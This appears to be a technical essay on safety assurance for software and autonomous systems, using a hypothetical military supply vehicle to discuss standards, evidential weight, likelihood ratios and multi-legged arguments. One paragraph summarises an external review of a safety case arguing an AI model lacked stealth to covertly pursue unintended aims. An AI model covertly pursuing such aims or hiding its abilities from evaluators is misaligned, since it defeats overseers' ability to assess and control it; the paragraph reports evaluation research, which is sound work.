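Defenders of process standards can point to aviation. Airliners have depended on critical software for decades, and investigators have not blamed any fatal airline crash on Level A code that failed to meet its requirements. There have been close calls, such as in 2008, when a fault in an air-data unit and a weakness in the flight-control software caused an Airbus A330 to pitch down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. But the overall record is very good, and DASA argues that decades of flying have shown that fixed safety objectives, including failure targets and assurance levels, produce safe designs.

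This record is strong evidence that aviation's whole approach works, but much weaker evidence that the tables do. Airliners also have trained pilots and duplicate systems, regulators examine each design, and manufacturers tend to change proven designs gradually. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the record comes from the 71 objectives.

The record also supports a narrower claim than the failure targets suggest. If it amounts to a billion flight hours without such a crash, the formula used for the supply vehicle's track trials gives about 63% confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours, and only if all the programs were similar enough to count together. A supplier who uses the tables for a new kind of ground vehicle has no comparable record to rely on.

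Uncrewed aircraft raise the same problem for civil aviation rules. Patchett and colleagues point out that the regulations assume a pilot on board, whose decisions nobody certifies as part of the aircraft. Software that takes over those decisions is doing a job that the existing failure analysis was not designed to cover.

### Hand-written code and learned behaviour

Teams working to DO-178C must measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

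The supply vehicle's brake controller might contain one decision, which is to brake if the object is a person and is within stopping distance. Three tests meet the Level A rule: a person nearby, a person far away and a bush nearby. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the vehicle would brake for the bush, and the team would notice. Coverage is useful here because the programmer wrote the rule into the code, so tests can exercise it.

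The neural network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply numbers from the image by stored numbers and add up the results. One picture of an empty track runs nearly every line. The few simple decisions, such as whether to replace a negative number with zero, take both branches thousands of times. The team could report complete coverage without showing the network a person. A soldier under netting and a real bush would run the same lines of code, and the stored numbers would determine the network's output.

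In the American scheme, index 1 requires only one task that index 2 does not, which is the analysis of code. So the extra work that the supply vehicle needs because of its autonomy is the work that reveals least about its network. An assessor could argue that the task also covers the training images and the stored numbers, since *MIL-STD-882E* defines software as including computer data, but the table does not describe how to analyze them.

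The other index 1 tasks are more useful. Analysts reviewing the requirements might notice that they omit netting, and safety testing can then include it. Patchett and colleagues also recommend separating the decision-making software and proving mathematically that it follows its rules. For the supply vehicle, engineers could prove that the controller brakes whenever the network reports a person, but they could not prove in the same way that the network reports every person, because that would again require a precise specification.

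Standards bodies have begun to address the problem. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a technical report on functional safety and AI that ISO and IEC published in 2024. But a technical report contains information rather than requirements, so a customer cannot use it as a table of compulsory tasks.

### What the UK standard makes of these schemes

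The Ministry of Defence allows contractors to use both IEC 61508 and the American standard if they fill the gaps. For IEC 61508, it accepts SILs that contractors set by a numerical risk calculation together with the ALARP method. It doubts simplified methods for all but simple, well-understood, low-risk systems. These methods include risk graphs, in which an assessor answers a few multiple-choice questions and follows the branches to a level. A risk graph is therefore unlikely to suit the supply vehicle.

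The Ministry finds that the American standard "does not address system design integrity requirements", so a contractor who adopts it must propose a scheme for grading them. The level of rigour does not fill this gap because it covers only software, which the Ministry deals with in a separate standard. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper by American engineers, similarly criticises the American standard's lack of detail on how to match safety measures to the level of risk, and suggests borrowing from the standard for road vehicles.

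Neither scheme requires a safety case as such. The contractor has to write the structured argument and use the completed tasks as evidence in it. The Ministry also warns that civil software standards may not adequately cover artificial intelligence.

A contractor can propose several ways to make up for missing evidence: a higher level, stricter test coverage, more independent review, or less dependence on the critical component. The supply vehicle's network already has the top American index, and stricter coverage would reveal little about it. Independent reviewers could examine the training images and the test scenario list. A separate radar that stopped the vehicle for any obstacle could reduce dependence on the network, as long as the radar did not tend to miss the same people.

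## What makes one piece of evidence strong or weak?

A customer can agree to such trades only after judging how much each piece of evidence is worth. The 2007 issue of Defence Standard 00-56 required sufficient evidence but gave little help with that judgement. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, gives the example of the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose project team had difficulty determining whether the engine-control and cockpit-display software was safe. The SoBP, or Standard of Best Practice, is guidance that safety researchers at the University of York wrote in 2009 with Ministry of Defence funding.

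*Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4: Towards Evidence-based Safety Standards* (Menon, Hawkins and McDermid, 2009) presents a framework for judging evidence and a vocabulary for the factors that matter. The York guidance also defines assurance as justifiable confidence in a claim, so the strength of a test report depends on the claim it is used to support. The supply vehicle's braking logs may give a lot of assurance that the brakes work but none that the network recognises people.

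The guidance lists what evidence must satisfy before a manager accepts a safety argument. For the supply vehicle's simulation, the criteria lead to questions like these:

| Criterion | Question about the simulation |
|---|---|
| Support for the requirement | Do the results bear on how often the vehicle fails to stop for people? |
| Visible chain of evidence | Can an outsider trace the total of 40 failures back to individual runs? |
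| Trustworthiness | Did the simulator and its operators record every run correctly? |
| Applicability | Do the simulated software, tracks and people match those in service? |
| Diversity | Does the safety case also contain evidence of other kinds? |

### Relevance and trustworthiness

Suppose the simulation is highly relevant because it reproduces the army's own tracks, runs the real network on realistic images and includes people crouching under netting. In one million encounters the vehicle fails to stop 40 times, below the target's limit of about 100.

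A reviewer then finds that the simulator sometimes crashed when the vehicle's outline overlapped a person's. The engineers had assumed the crashes were software bugs and rerun the 300 affected encounters. But the outlines overlap only if the vehicle has hit somebody. Counting those 300 as failures, the vehicle failed about once in 2,900 encounters, more than three times the target rate. The simulation addressed the right claim, but the engineers' failure count was too low.

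Now suppose the records are perfect, and another team has repeated every run with the same result. But to save computing time, the developer had the simulator send the controller each person's exact position instead of generating images. The runs therefore tested the controller and the brakes, but not the network that detects people. The results are excellent evidence that the vehicle can stop once it has detected somebody, but they provide no evidence that it will detect people in the first place.

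Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, observe that the integrity of evidence is generally easier to defend than its appropriateness. A reviewer can check version numbers and calibration records against a list. But judging whether computer-generated people are similar enough to soldiers requires knowing what the network responds to, which even its developers may not know. Reviewers short of time may therefore concentrate on the records.

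### Counting one merit twice

The factors interact, as Menon, Hawkins and McDermid show with sample discussions. An assessor who scores each factor separately can count the same merit twice. Suppose engineers replay 200 of the track encounters in the simulator and get the same stopping distances. The assessor credits this under trustworthiness, because the simulator is accurate, and again under applicability, because the simulated vehicle behaves like the real one. Both entries describe the same agreement between simulator and track, so the simulation looks stronger than it is.

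Assessors can guard against double counting by writing down the fact behind each mark. If the same fact appears twice, they have to explain what the second mark adds.

### Gaps in knowledge

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that limits confidence in a claim. One example is not knowing how closely the simulated people resemble soldiers in heavy rain. Menon and colleagues consider such gaps almost inevitable, so the contractor has to justify the ones that remain.

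Hawkins and colleagues would put these justifications in a separate confidence argument. The safety argument then contains only claims about the hazards and how the system controls them, while the confidence argument contains the reasons to believe those claims. Its author links it to each part of the safety argument that is assumed to be sound, such as a step from smaller claims to a larger one, background information like a list of hazards, or evidence offered in support of a claim. For each part, the author gives reasons to trust it, lists the deficits and explains why they are acceptable.

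When writers mix the two kinds of argument, they tend to include anything that might bear on safety, and readers lose sight of the weak points. Hawkins and colleagues say that separating the two made their safety arguments smaller and clearer, though they call this experience preliminary. They also concede that a large safety case may contain too many assertions to cover, in which case writers should start with those that matter most for reducing risk.

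Hawkins and colleagues use a hypothetical insulin pump as their worked example. The safety argument relies on a design document, which would no longer describe the pump correctly if a patient had altered the pump. They accept this deficit for two reasons. There are no reports of patients tampering with the pump, which suggests that the deficit hides no counter-evidence. The pump's own checks would also probably detect tampering and raise an alarm, so the safety argument does not depend heavily on patients leaving the pump alone. Their method requires at least one reason of this kind for each deficit.

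If a deficit is unacceptable, the team can change the design, restrict how people use the system, add an independent source of evidence or improve the evidence it has. If the deficit concerns soldiers under netting, the supply vehicle's developer could fit a separate radar, or the army could keep the vehicle away from units that use nets. The trials team could also stage encounters with nets.

Menon and colleagues add a cost test modelled on ALARP. They call a deficit "intolerable" if its possible effect on the safety argument is too large to justify, and "broadly acceptable" if the effect is negligible. A team may accept a deficit between these extremes only if the cost of addressing it is out of proportion to its effect. That effect depends on how much the claim matters to safety and how much the deficit reduces confidence in it. Poorly simulated rain, for example, might be intolerable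 for a claim about detecting people but broadly acceptable for one about stopping distances on dry ground.

They suggest that this test could help a team become as confident as reasonably practicable, a principle that the nuclear study group discussed as a companion to ALARP. But the team has to estimate the value of information before obtaining it, and trials with nets might confirm or refute the claim about detecting people. Menon and colleagues recommend looking at the counter-evidence that similar projects have found, but the developer of an unfamiliar vehicle may have no such project to consult.

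Teams can also treat a confidence argument as another form to fill in. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) argues that changing how teams prepare safety cases will help more than new notations and tools. Under the paper's method, teams look for ways the system may be unsafe, partly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes.

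For an insulin pump, a lack of tampering reports is reassuring only if somebody would normally report tampering. If patients who alter their pumps don't tell anyone, there will be no reports whether or not tampering occurs.

### A trial that unsafe designs also pass

Bloomfield and Rushby base their measure of evidential weight on this comparison. Evidence has to fit a claim and also distinguish it from its opposite, the counterclaim.

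Suppose a customer has 1,000 vehicle designs, of which 900 are safe, and can put them through either of two trials. In the easy trial, 99% of safe designs and 90% of unsafe ones pass. In the hard trial, 95% of safe designs pass, but only 5% of unsafe ones do.

| | Easy trial | Hard trial |
|---|---|---|
| Safe designs that pass | 891 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Unsafe designs that pass | 90 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
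| Confidence that a design is safe before the trial | 90% | 90% |
| Confidence after a pass | 90.8% | 99.4% |
| Confidence after a failure | 47% | 32% |

About 91% of designs that pass the easy trial are safe, but so are 90% of all designs. A developer who quotes only the first figure is telling the truth but makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. Passing the easy trial reduces the customer's doubt only from 10% to 9.2%, while passing the hard trial reduces it to 0.6%.

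The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a pass it is 99/90, or 1.1, in the easy trial and 95/5, or 19, in the hard one. The ratio acts on the odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

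The customer starts with odds of 9 to 1. A pass raises them to 9.9 to 1 in the easy trial and 171 to 1 in the hard one, which gives the percentages in the table.

Bloomfield and Rushby take their main measure from I. J. Good, who developed it with Alan Turing while breaking codes in the Second World War. Good's weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

weight = log [P(evidence | claim) / P(evidence | counterclaim)]

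With base-10 logarithms, a pass has a weight of 0.04 in the easy trial and 1.28 in the hard one. Irrelevant evidence has a weight of zero, and counter-evidence has a negative weight.

The easy trial is still worth running if it is cheap. Only 1% of safe designs fail it, compared with 10% of unsafe ones, so a failure divides the odds that the design is safe by ten. The customer should take a failure seriously and give a pass little credit. Developers have the opposite incentive, because even an unsafe design will probably pass.

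Likelihood ratios also show how much double counting inflates confidence. Suppose the agreement between simulator and track has a likelihood ratio of 3. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence should end at 75%, but one who counts the agreement twice multiplies the odds by 9 and ends at 90%.

Other measures capture slightly different things. Bloomfield and Rushby take one from John Maynard Keynes, the logarithm of the ratio of confidence after the evidence to confidence before it. This score depends heavily on the starting confidence. A pass in the hard trial scores 0.28 from a starting confidence of 50% but only 0.04 from 90%, where no evidence could score above 0.05. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using several measures because each makes assessors think about different probabilities. Good's measure makes them consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, which people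 who want a system to pass tend to neglect.

### What the counterclaim includes

A vehicle can be unsafe in many ways, and each gives a different likelihood ratio. If the supply vehicle exactly meets its target of one failure in 10,000 encounters, it has a 63% chance of completing the 4,602 track encounters without a failure. The perfect result can then be compared with what less safe vehicles would achieve:

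| How the less safe vehicle fails | Chance of a perfect result | Likelihood ratio in favour of the vehicle on target |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 5,000 encounters | 40% | 1.6 |
| Once in 1,000 encounters | 1% | 63 |
| Once in 10,000 encounters, and whenever somebody is under a net | 63% | 1 |

The trials are strong evidence that the vehicle is not ten times worse than its target, but weak evidence that it is not twice as bad. They are no evidence against the netting fault, because nobody staged an encounter with a net. To give the trials a single ratio, an assessor would have to decide how plausible each kind of unsafe vehicle is, and an unfamiliar system may have faults nobody has thought to include.

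Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of evidence whose weight is zero. Engineers have thoroughly checked a test oracle, the means of deciding whether a test result is correct, but against the previous version of the system, and the requirements have changed a little since then. The check could have gone just as well whether or not the oracle can handle the new requirements, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that it has no value. Strictly, this holds only for faults involving the changed requirements, since the check might have exposed other faults in the oracle.

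Bloomfield and Rushby separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful", so that any gap between the two is visible. Their example is American aircraft that returned damaged from missions in the Second World War. The fuselages had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot and the engines 1.11. These counts showed where an aircraft could be hit and still return, so they did not mean that the fuselage needed armour more. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back, and advised putting armour where the returning aircraft had fewer holes.

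The supply vehicle's field record has a similar problem. With a soldier supervising, the vehicle hit nobody in 900 encounters. The useful claim is that it would rarely hit anybody without the soldier, but the two button presses don't show whether that is true.

Evidence can also raise confidence in a claim with several parts without supporting every part. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, somebody draws a card and reports that it is an ace. The chance that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, but the chance that it is red stays at one half. Similarly, successful daylight trials raise confidence that the vehicle detects people both by day and by night, even if they provide no evidence about its performance at night. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require support for every part of such a claim.

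### Weighing evidence in practice

Many likelihoods have to come from expert opinion because nobody has, for example, 100 unsafe supply vehicles to test. In *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) advise against numerical values in most cases and prefer rough grades such as low, medium and high. Experts can also choose from a short scale of phrases with standard values, such as 0.9 for "confident" and 0.1 for "surprised". Evidence that moves an expert from neutral to confident scores 0.26 on Keynes's measure, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". They use such measures to check that the weight of evidence crosses a threshold, though someone still has to choose that threshold.

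*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a published case in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Part of the evidence was the model's poor performance on tests of stealth. The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the stealth of the most skilled humans on those tasks, but only weak support for the claim that mattered for deployment, which was that it lacked such stealth in actual use.

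They published grades rather than numbers in their main analysis because likelihoods were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. More precise arithmetic would not have settled the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would carry over to deployment. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued the exercise because it made them examine the tests from different angles, but they found the outputs "not directly useful". The result is modest even though one of the paper's authors helped to develop the method, but a single review cannot show how well the method would work elsewhere.

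Few practitioners seem to use Assurance 2.0. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two identified it as a way to gain confidence. The methods listed in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) include gut feeling and scores from 0 to 10. The study also reports that timing is an obstacle, since an assessment made too early may not be useful and one made too late can produce more problems than a project can handle.

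For a single trial, it is best to compare the claim with its counterclaim before the trial starts. The supply vehicle's engineers could have listed the faults they suspected and worked out how a vehicle with each fault would perform on the track. If netting had been on the list, they would have known to put a dummy under a net.

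## How much confidence does a second line of evidence add?

A trial that most unsafe designs would fail can still mislead if one of its assumptions is false. If the test track's instruments sometimes record a collision as a stop, running ten times as many encounters does not correct the error. Engineers therefore often support an important claim with a second line of evidence, which they hope does not depend on the same assumptions.

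People building safety cases combined lines of evidence for years without a theory of how much a second line adds to confidence. In its 1997 software standard, the Ministry of Defence suggested combining logical proof with statistical testing. The Sizewell B safety case combined evidence about how engineers had developed the protection software with direct examination of the finished program. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) developed a tentative theory, first presented in 2003. They call each line of evidence an argument leg, which consists of a claim, evidence and assumptions, and they call an argument with two or more legs "multi-legged".

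### The analogy with redundant equipment

A nuclear plant may have two protection channels, one monitoring temperature and the other pressure, either of which can shut down the reactor. The pair fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, so it is always at least as reliable as the better channel.

Bloomfield and Littlewood apply the same reasoning to evidence, where the failure to avoid is accepting a false claim. An assessor who rejects the claim whenever either line of evidence counts against it will make this mistake only if both lines are misleading.

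Two lines of evidence are independent if the doubt left by both together is the doubt left by one multiplied by the doubt left by the other. If two independent lines each give 90% confidence, together they give 99%, because 10% of 10% is 1%. Real lines are probably rarely this independent, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Finding a false assumption in one line suggests that the team doesn't understand the system well, which is a reason to doubt the other line too.

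### When both lines may be unsound

Suppose the supply vehicle's developer has extended the track trials and improved the simulation until either would settle the claim, provided its assumptions hold. A line is unsound if they don't. An assessor gives each line a 5% chance of being unsound. The chance that both are unsound depends on how the two are related, which is easiest to see by counting 10,000 similar safety cases:

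| How the lines are related | Both unsound | Only one unsound | Both sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25 (0.25%) | 950 | 9,025 |
| Simulation unsound in 30% of the cases where the trials are | 150 (1.5%) | 700 | 9,150 |
| Always unsound together | 500 (5%) | 0 | 9,500 |

The calculation is the same in each row:

chance both are unsound = chance the trials are unsound × chance the simulation is unsound when the trials are

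The chance that both lines are unsound is 0.25% if finding a fault in the trials would tell the assessor nothing about the simulation, because the second factor then stays at 5%. The chance could be 1.5% if the two teams worked separately but used some of the same scenarios. It is 5% if the teams share every mistake that matters, because the simulation then gives no protection against an unsound trial. It would be zero if one line were always sound when the other was not.

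Once the assessor has estimated how reliable the trials are, the confidence that the simulation adds depends only on how well it performs when the trials are wrong. A simulation that is usually right adds little if it is wrong in the same rare cases as the trials.

Even an unlikely shared error can account for most of the chance that both lines are unsound. Suppose there is a 1% chance that everyone has misunderstood where the army will use the vehicle, which would make both lines unsound. If the rest of each line's 5% chance of being unsound is independent, the chance that both are unsound is about 1.16%, more than four times what it would be if the lines were fully independent. Improving either line separately could reduce that chance by at most 0.16 percentage points.

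These percentages measure doubt about the evidence, not the chance that the claim is false. The vehicle may meet its target even if both lines of evidence are unsound. If vehicles met the target in 80% of such cases, the 1.5% chance that both lines are unsound would leave only a 0.3% chance that the claim is false. The doubt would be much greater if the same mistake also affected the vehicle. A team that forgot about camouflage netting in its scenarios might also have left it out of the training images, so the vehicle would often be unsafe when the case was unsound. Without evidence on this point, Bloomfield and Littlewood make the worst-case assumption that the claim is false whenever both lines are unsound.

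### Which probabilities can be multiplied

The chance that two independent lines of evidence are both unsound is the product of their separate chances, but multiplying the doubts that remain about the claim after each line can give the wrong answer. Suppose the assessor was already 80% confident in the vehicle, and either line alone would raise this to 90%. Multiplying the two 10% doubts gives 1%, or 99% confidence, which is too high because it counts the starting confidence twice. The correct calculation uses odds. The assessor started at 4 to 1, and either line alone would raise the odds to 9 to 1, which is a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Both lines together raise them to 4 × 2.25 × 2.25, or about 20 to 1, which is 95% confidence.

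That calculation assumes that the two results are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. Favourable results usually occur together because a safe vehicle does well in both the trials and the simulation, which doesn't violate the assumption. The assumption fails if unsafe vehicles that pass one also tend to pass the other.

Two lines of evidence can miss the same unsafe vehicles more often than independence would predict, even if the two teams share nothing. Suppose half of all unsafe vehicles have an obvious fault that both lines always catch, and the other half have a subtle fault that each line misses half the time. Each line passes 25% of unsafe vehicles, so if the lines were independent, both would pass 6.25%. Both actually pass 12.5%, because any unsafe vehicle that passes one line must have the subtle fault, which the other line misses half the time. An assessor can treat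 the lines as independent only if they know which fault the vehicle has, not just that it is unsafe.

*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) describes a case where multiplying two probabilities is justified. A complex channel runs part of an aircraft, and a simple monitor watches for unsafe behaviour. Rushby multiplies the channel's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. Multiplying the two failure rates would be wrong because both may fail in the same difficult conditions, but whether the monitor is perfect is settled before any demand arises. If the channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Assessors' beliefs about the two numbers may still be linked, so Rushby reserves some probability for causes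 that would affect both.

Assessors may also be unsure whether two lines of evidence are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Tests give 95% confidence, and a tool that examines the code without running it gives 90%. Multiplying the remaining doubts, 5% and 10%, gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the lines are diverse and independent enough, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is less than either line gives alone.

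That penalty is too harsh if the only concern is that the two lines of evidence overlap. Even if they overlap completely, the tests still provide 95% confidence, as Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula for overlapping evidence shows. Giving 90% weight to the result for independent evidence and 10% to the result for complete overlap produces about 99% confidence.

### Different assumptions and different strengths

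Suppose a line of statistical tests would leave 10% doubt even if all its assumptions held, and there is a 10% chance that they don't. Bloomfield and Littlewood put the total doubt at no more than 19%, which is the 10% chance of false assumptions plus 10% of the remaining 90%. More tests of the same kind can reduce only the second part, so they can raise confidence from 81% towards 90% but no further.

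A second statistical line with different assumptions reduces the other part. If the assessor cautiously assumes that two sound lines are no better than one, the results are:

| Chance that both lines have false assumptions | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% (always false together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as with independence) | 89.1% |
| 0.5% | 89.55% |
| 0% | 90% |

If the two lines' assumptions are independent, the second line removes nearly all the doubt that came from the first line's assumptions. Confidence still cannot exceed 90% in this calculation because of the cautious assumption about two sound lines. It would be 97.2% if two sound lines together settled the claim, but Bloomfield and Littlewood consider that assumption perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

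A team can do better than independence by designing the second line around the known weaknesses of the first. For example, if the track trials depend on the assumption that dummies resemble people, the second line might use recordings of real soldiers. Because the second line can't rely on the same convenient assumptions, it will probably need more evidence to give the same confidence.

Lines of evidence can also support claims of different strengths. A mathematical proof might show that a protection program has no faults of a certain kind, while tests show only that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The stronger claim implies the weaker one, so the proof also supports the claim about the failure rate. Suppose the proof has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, and the tests leave 19% doubt as before. If the lines are independent, the claim about the failure rate is in doubt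 only when both the proof is unsound and the tests are inadequate. The chance of this is 10% of 19%, or 1.9%, so confidence rises to 98.1%.

Adding a proof to the tests increases confidence more than adding a second set of tests, because a sound proof leaves no statistical doubt. But a single test failure would refute the claim that the system is perfect, and the proof would then provide no support. The tests might still be enough to support the weaker claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, since one failure among several thousand successes can be consistent with that rate.

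Some arrangements protect against narrower problems. A British air traffic standard uses a deliberately simple second line of evidence to compensate for serious weaknesses in an extensive main one. Other projects give the same evidence to two teams that do not communicate. This can reveal a mistake in one team's analysis, but both teams would start with the same bad data if, for example, the track instruments missed a collision.

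Here, a second line of evidence means further evidence for the same part of a claim. Night trials added to daylight trials do not count, because they cover a different part of the claim and each part needs its own support.

### Testing and verification in one model

Bloomfield and Littlewood keep the probability of a false assumption fixed when favourable results arrive. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, let the results change that probability. They study an idealised protection system claimed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. One line of evidence is a set of tests with no failures, and the other is a formal verification, a proof that the system matches its specification.

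They represent the problem as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities directly affect others. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities pointing to it, and Bayes' theorem updates the whole network when somebody observes a result. There are six quantities:

- the system's true probability of failure on demand;
- whether the specification is correct;
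- whether the test oracle, which decides if each test result is right, is correct;
- whether the tests show any failures;
- whether the system passes verification;
- whether the assessor accepts the claim.

The specification affects the system, the oracle and the verification. If it is wrong, the system is likely to be worse and the oracle may well be wrong too, since engineers usually work out the expected test results from the specification.

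If the oracle is correct, a system with failure probability *s* passes *n* tests with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that a wrong oracle misses every failure. They also assume that every system passes verification against a wrong specification, while verification against a correct one can occasionally pass a faulty system or reject a perfect one. For simplicity, they assume that the test demands match real use exactly.

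An assessor expresses their beliefs as 12 numbers. Three describe how likely the specification and oracle are to be correct, separately and together. Six describe the system's likely failure rate, including the chance that it is perfect, under a correct or a wrong specification. Two are the verification's error rates, and the last is the number of tests. Littlewood and Wright derived a formula for the remaining doubt, instead of only running the network on a computer, so that they could see why the answer changed.

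In the first example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, verification against a correct specification makes no errors, and the system passes 4,602 tests. The doubt about the claim is 0.022% if the test oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong in that case. The favourable evidence is the same in both cases.

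They then allow errors in the verification and compare each line alone with the two together. In this set of results, the specification and the oracle are equally likely to be correct, and they tend to be wrong together:

| Chance that each of specification and oracle is correct | Doubt after verification alone | Doubt after testing alone | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
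| 60% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| 40% | 23% | 20% | 19% |

The second line of evidence adds a little confidence in every row. In the top row, the oracle is wrong in half of the cases where the specification is wrong, and adding verification to the tests removes only about a sixth of the doubt.

Littlewood and Wright found a much larger benefit when they assumed different beliefs. Each line alone left 12% doubt, and the two together left 4.5%. They summarise this result by saying that a second line can reduce doubt to about a third of its original level in a "reasonably plausible example".

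The beliefs behind that result are less plausible than they appear. Littlewood and Wright describe the link between specification and oracle as slightly stronger than before, but the probabilities they give reverse it. The oracle is wrong in about 62% of the cases where the specification is correct, but in only 29% of those where it is wrong. Their formula gives 6.9% doubt if the specification and oracle are independent. If the link is equally strong in the more natural direction, it gives 9.1%, and the second line would remove only about a quarter of the doubt.

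Even the 4.5% is about three times the 1.4% an assessor would get by multiplying 12% by 12%. The assessor in this example is about 80% confident before seeing any evidence, and multiplying the doubts counts that confidence twice.

### When favourable evidence lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright found that a second favourable line of evidence can reduce confidence, although the analogy with redundant equipment suggests that it never should. They also found that even a single favourable line can reduce confidence.

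In one example, an assessor is initially 99.6% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. After the system passes all 17,921 tests, the assessor's confidence falls to 66.8%.

The assessor was almost certain that the system had faults, but thought it would fail only about once in 2,500 demands, comfortably within the limit. At that rate, the tests would produce about seven failures. If the specification was correct and the oracle worked, the chance of seeing no failures was about one in 150, whereas a broken oracle was certain to report none. Seeing no failures therefore raises the probability that the oracle is broken from 0.6% to 47%.

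Almost all the new doubt about the system comes from the chance that its specification is wrong, which rises from 0.4% to 33%. A wrong oracle would not by itself make the system unsafe, but the assessor believed that it usually came with a wrong specification, and that a system built to a wrong specification would fail on about a third of all demands.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) shows the same kind of effect with witnesses at a police line-up. In its model, a witness at an unbiased line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. One line-up in 100 is biased, and there each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, three witnesses who all pick the suspect give about 94% confidence in guilt, and no number of unanimous witnesses gives 95%. Ten give only about 59%, because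 ten witnesses would rarely all agree unless the line-up was biased.

In the line-up, bias is equally common for guilty and innocent suspects, so discovering it moves the court back towards its starting confidence of 50%. But Littlewood and Wright's assessor ends up well below the starting point, because a wrong oracle is linked to a bad system through the specification.

Successful verification can also reduce confidence. In another example, a proof lowers it from 99.97% to 77%. The assessor thought that almost every system would have some fault, so only about one in 1,000 would pass verification against a correct specification, while all would pass against a wrong one. The successful proof is therefore strong evidence that the specification is wrong.

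The most surprising example involves two lines that each raise confidence when used alone:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim | Chance that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.03% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

Adding the verification to the tests raises the doubt about the claim from 0.04% to 3.3%. Before any evidence, most of the doubt concerns unreliable systems built to a correct specification. Verification rules out nearly all of these, which removes more doubt than it adds by making a wrong specification more likely. But the tests also rule out nearly all of them, so if the tests come first, verification has almost no unreliable systems left to rule out. It still makes a wrong specification about 90 times more likely than it was after the tests.

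Littlewood and Wright put more emphasis on the tests, which increase doubt about the oracle and therefore about the specification. In their figures, however, the tests raise the chance of a wrong specification only from 0.03% to 0.04%.

They left open whether real experts would hold beliefs like these, and some of the numbers are hard to believe, such as near-certainty that the specification is correct. The assumption that a wrong specification lets every system pass also exaggerates the effect. But adding verification to the tests can also reduce confidence under the more ordinary beliefs in the top row of the earlier table, if the link between specification and oracle is stronger. By their formula, this happens once the oracle is wrong in more than about 70% of the cases where the specification is wrong. If the two are always wrong together, adding verification raises the doubt from 8.8%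 to 10.4%.

Littlewood and Wright searched for a case where tests that were favourable by themselves reduced confidence after a favourable verification, and found none. In one case, however, the tests raised confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%. Passing tests can never reduce confidence in a claim that the system is perfect, because a perfect system always passes.

An assessor cannot calculate the combined confidence from two lines of evidence using only the confidence each gives separately. Someone also has to model how a mistake in one is related to a mistake in the other, and different models can fit the same separate results. The analogy with redundant systems therefore also fails in a more practical way, because engineers can build such a system by connecting two finished channels.

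### Reducing the doubt that two lines share

If doubt about the oracle limits how much confidence the tests can add, a team may gain more by checking the oracle than by running more tests. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a network adapted from Littlewood and Wright's, using probabilities they say they "plucked from the air". Their model has a weak oracle, so an incorrect system has a 33% chance of passing its tests. A pass reduces doubt about the system from about 1.5% to 0.5%.

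The team must then assess whether the specification is testable before testing begins, since a clear specification makes a correct oracle more likely. Among projects that pass this check, an incorrect system has only a 13% chance of passing its tests. The doubt that remains after a system passes its tests falls to 0.15%, partly because the check also makes a wrong specification less likely.

Engineers could check the supply vehicle's scoring by staging some encounters with the brakes disconnected and seeing whether the instruments record the collisions. If they do, a perfect result in the real trials is less likely to be the result of instruments missing failures. The check would not show whether the trials left out a scenario, so the scenario list would still need outside review.

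## When do separate lines of evidence fail together?

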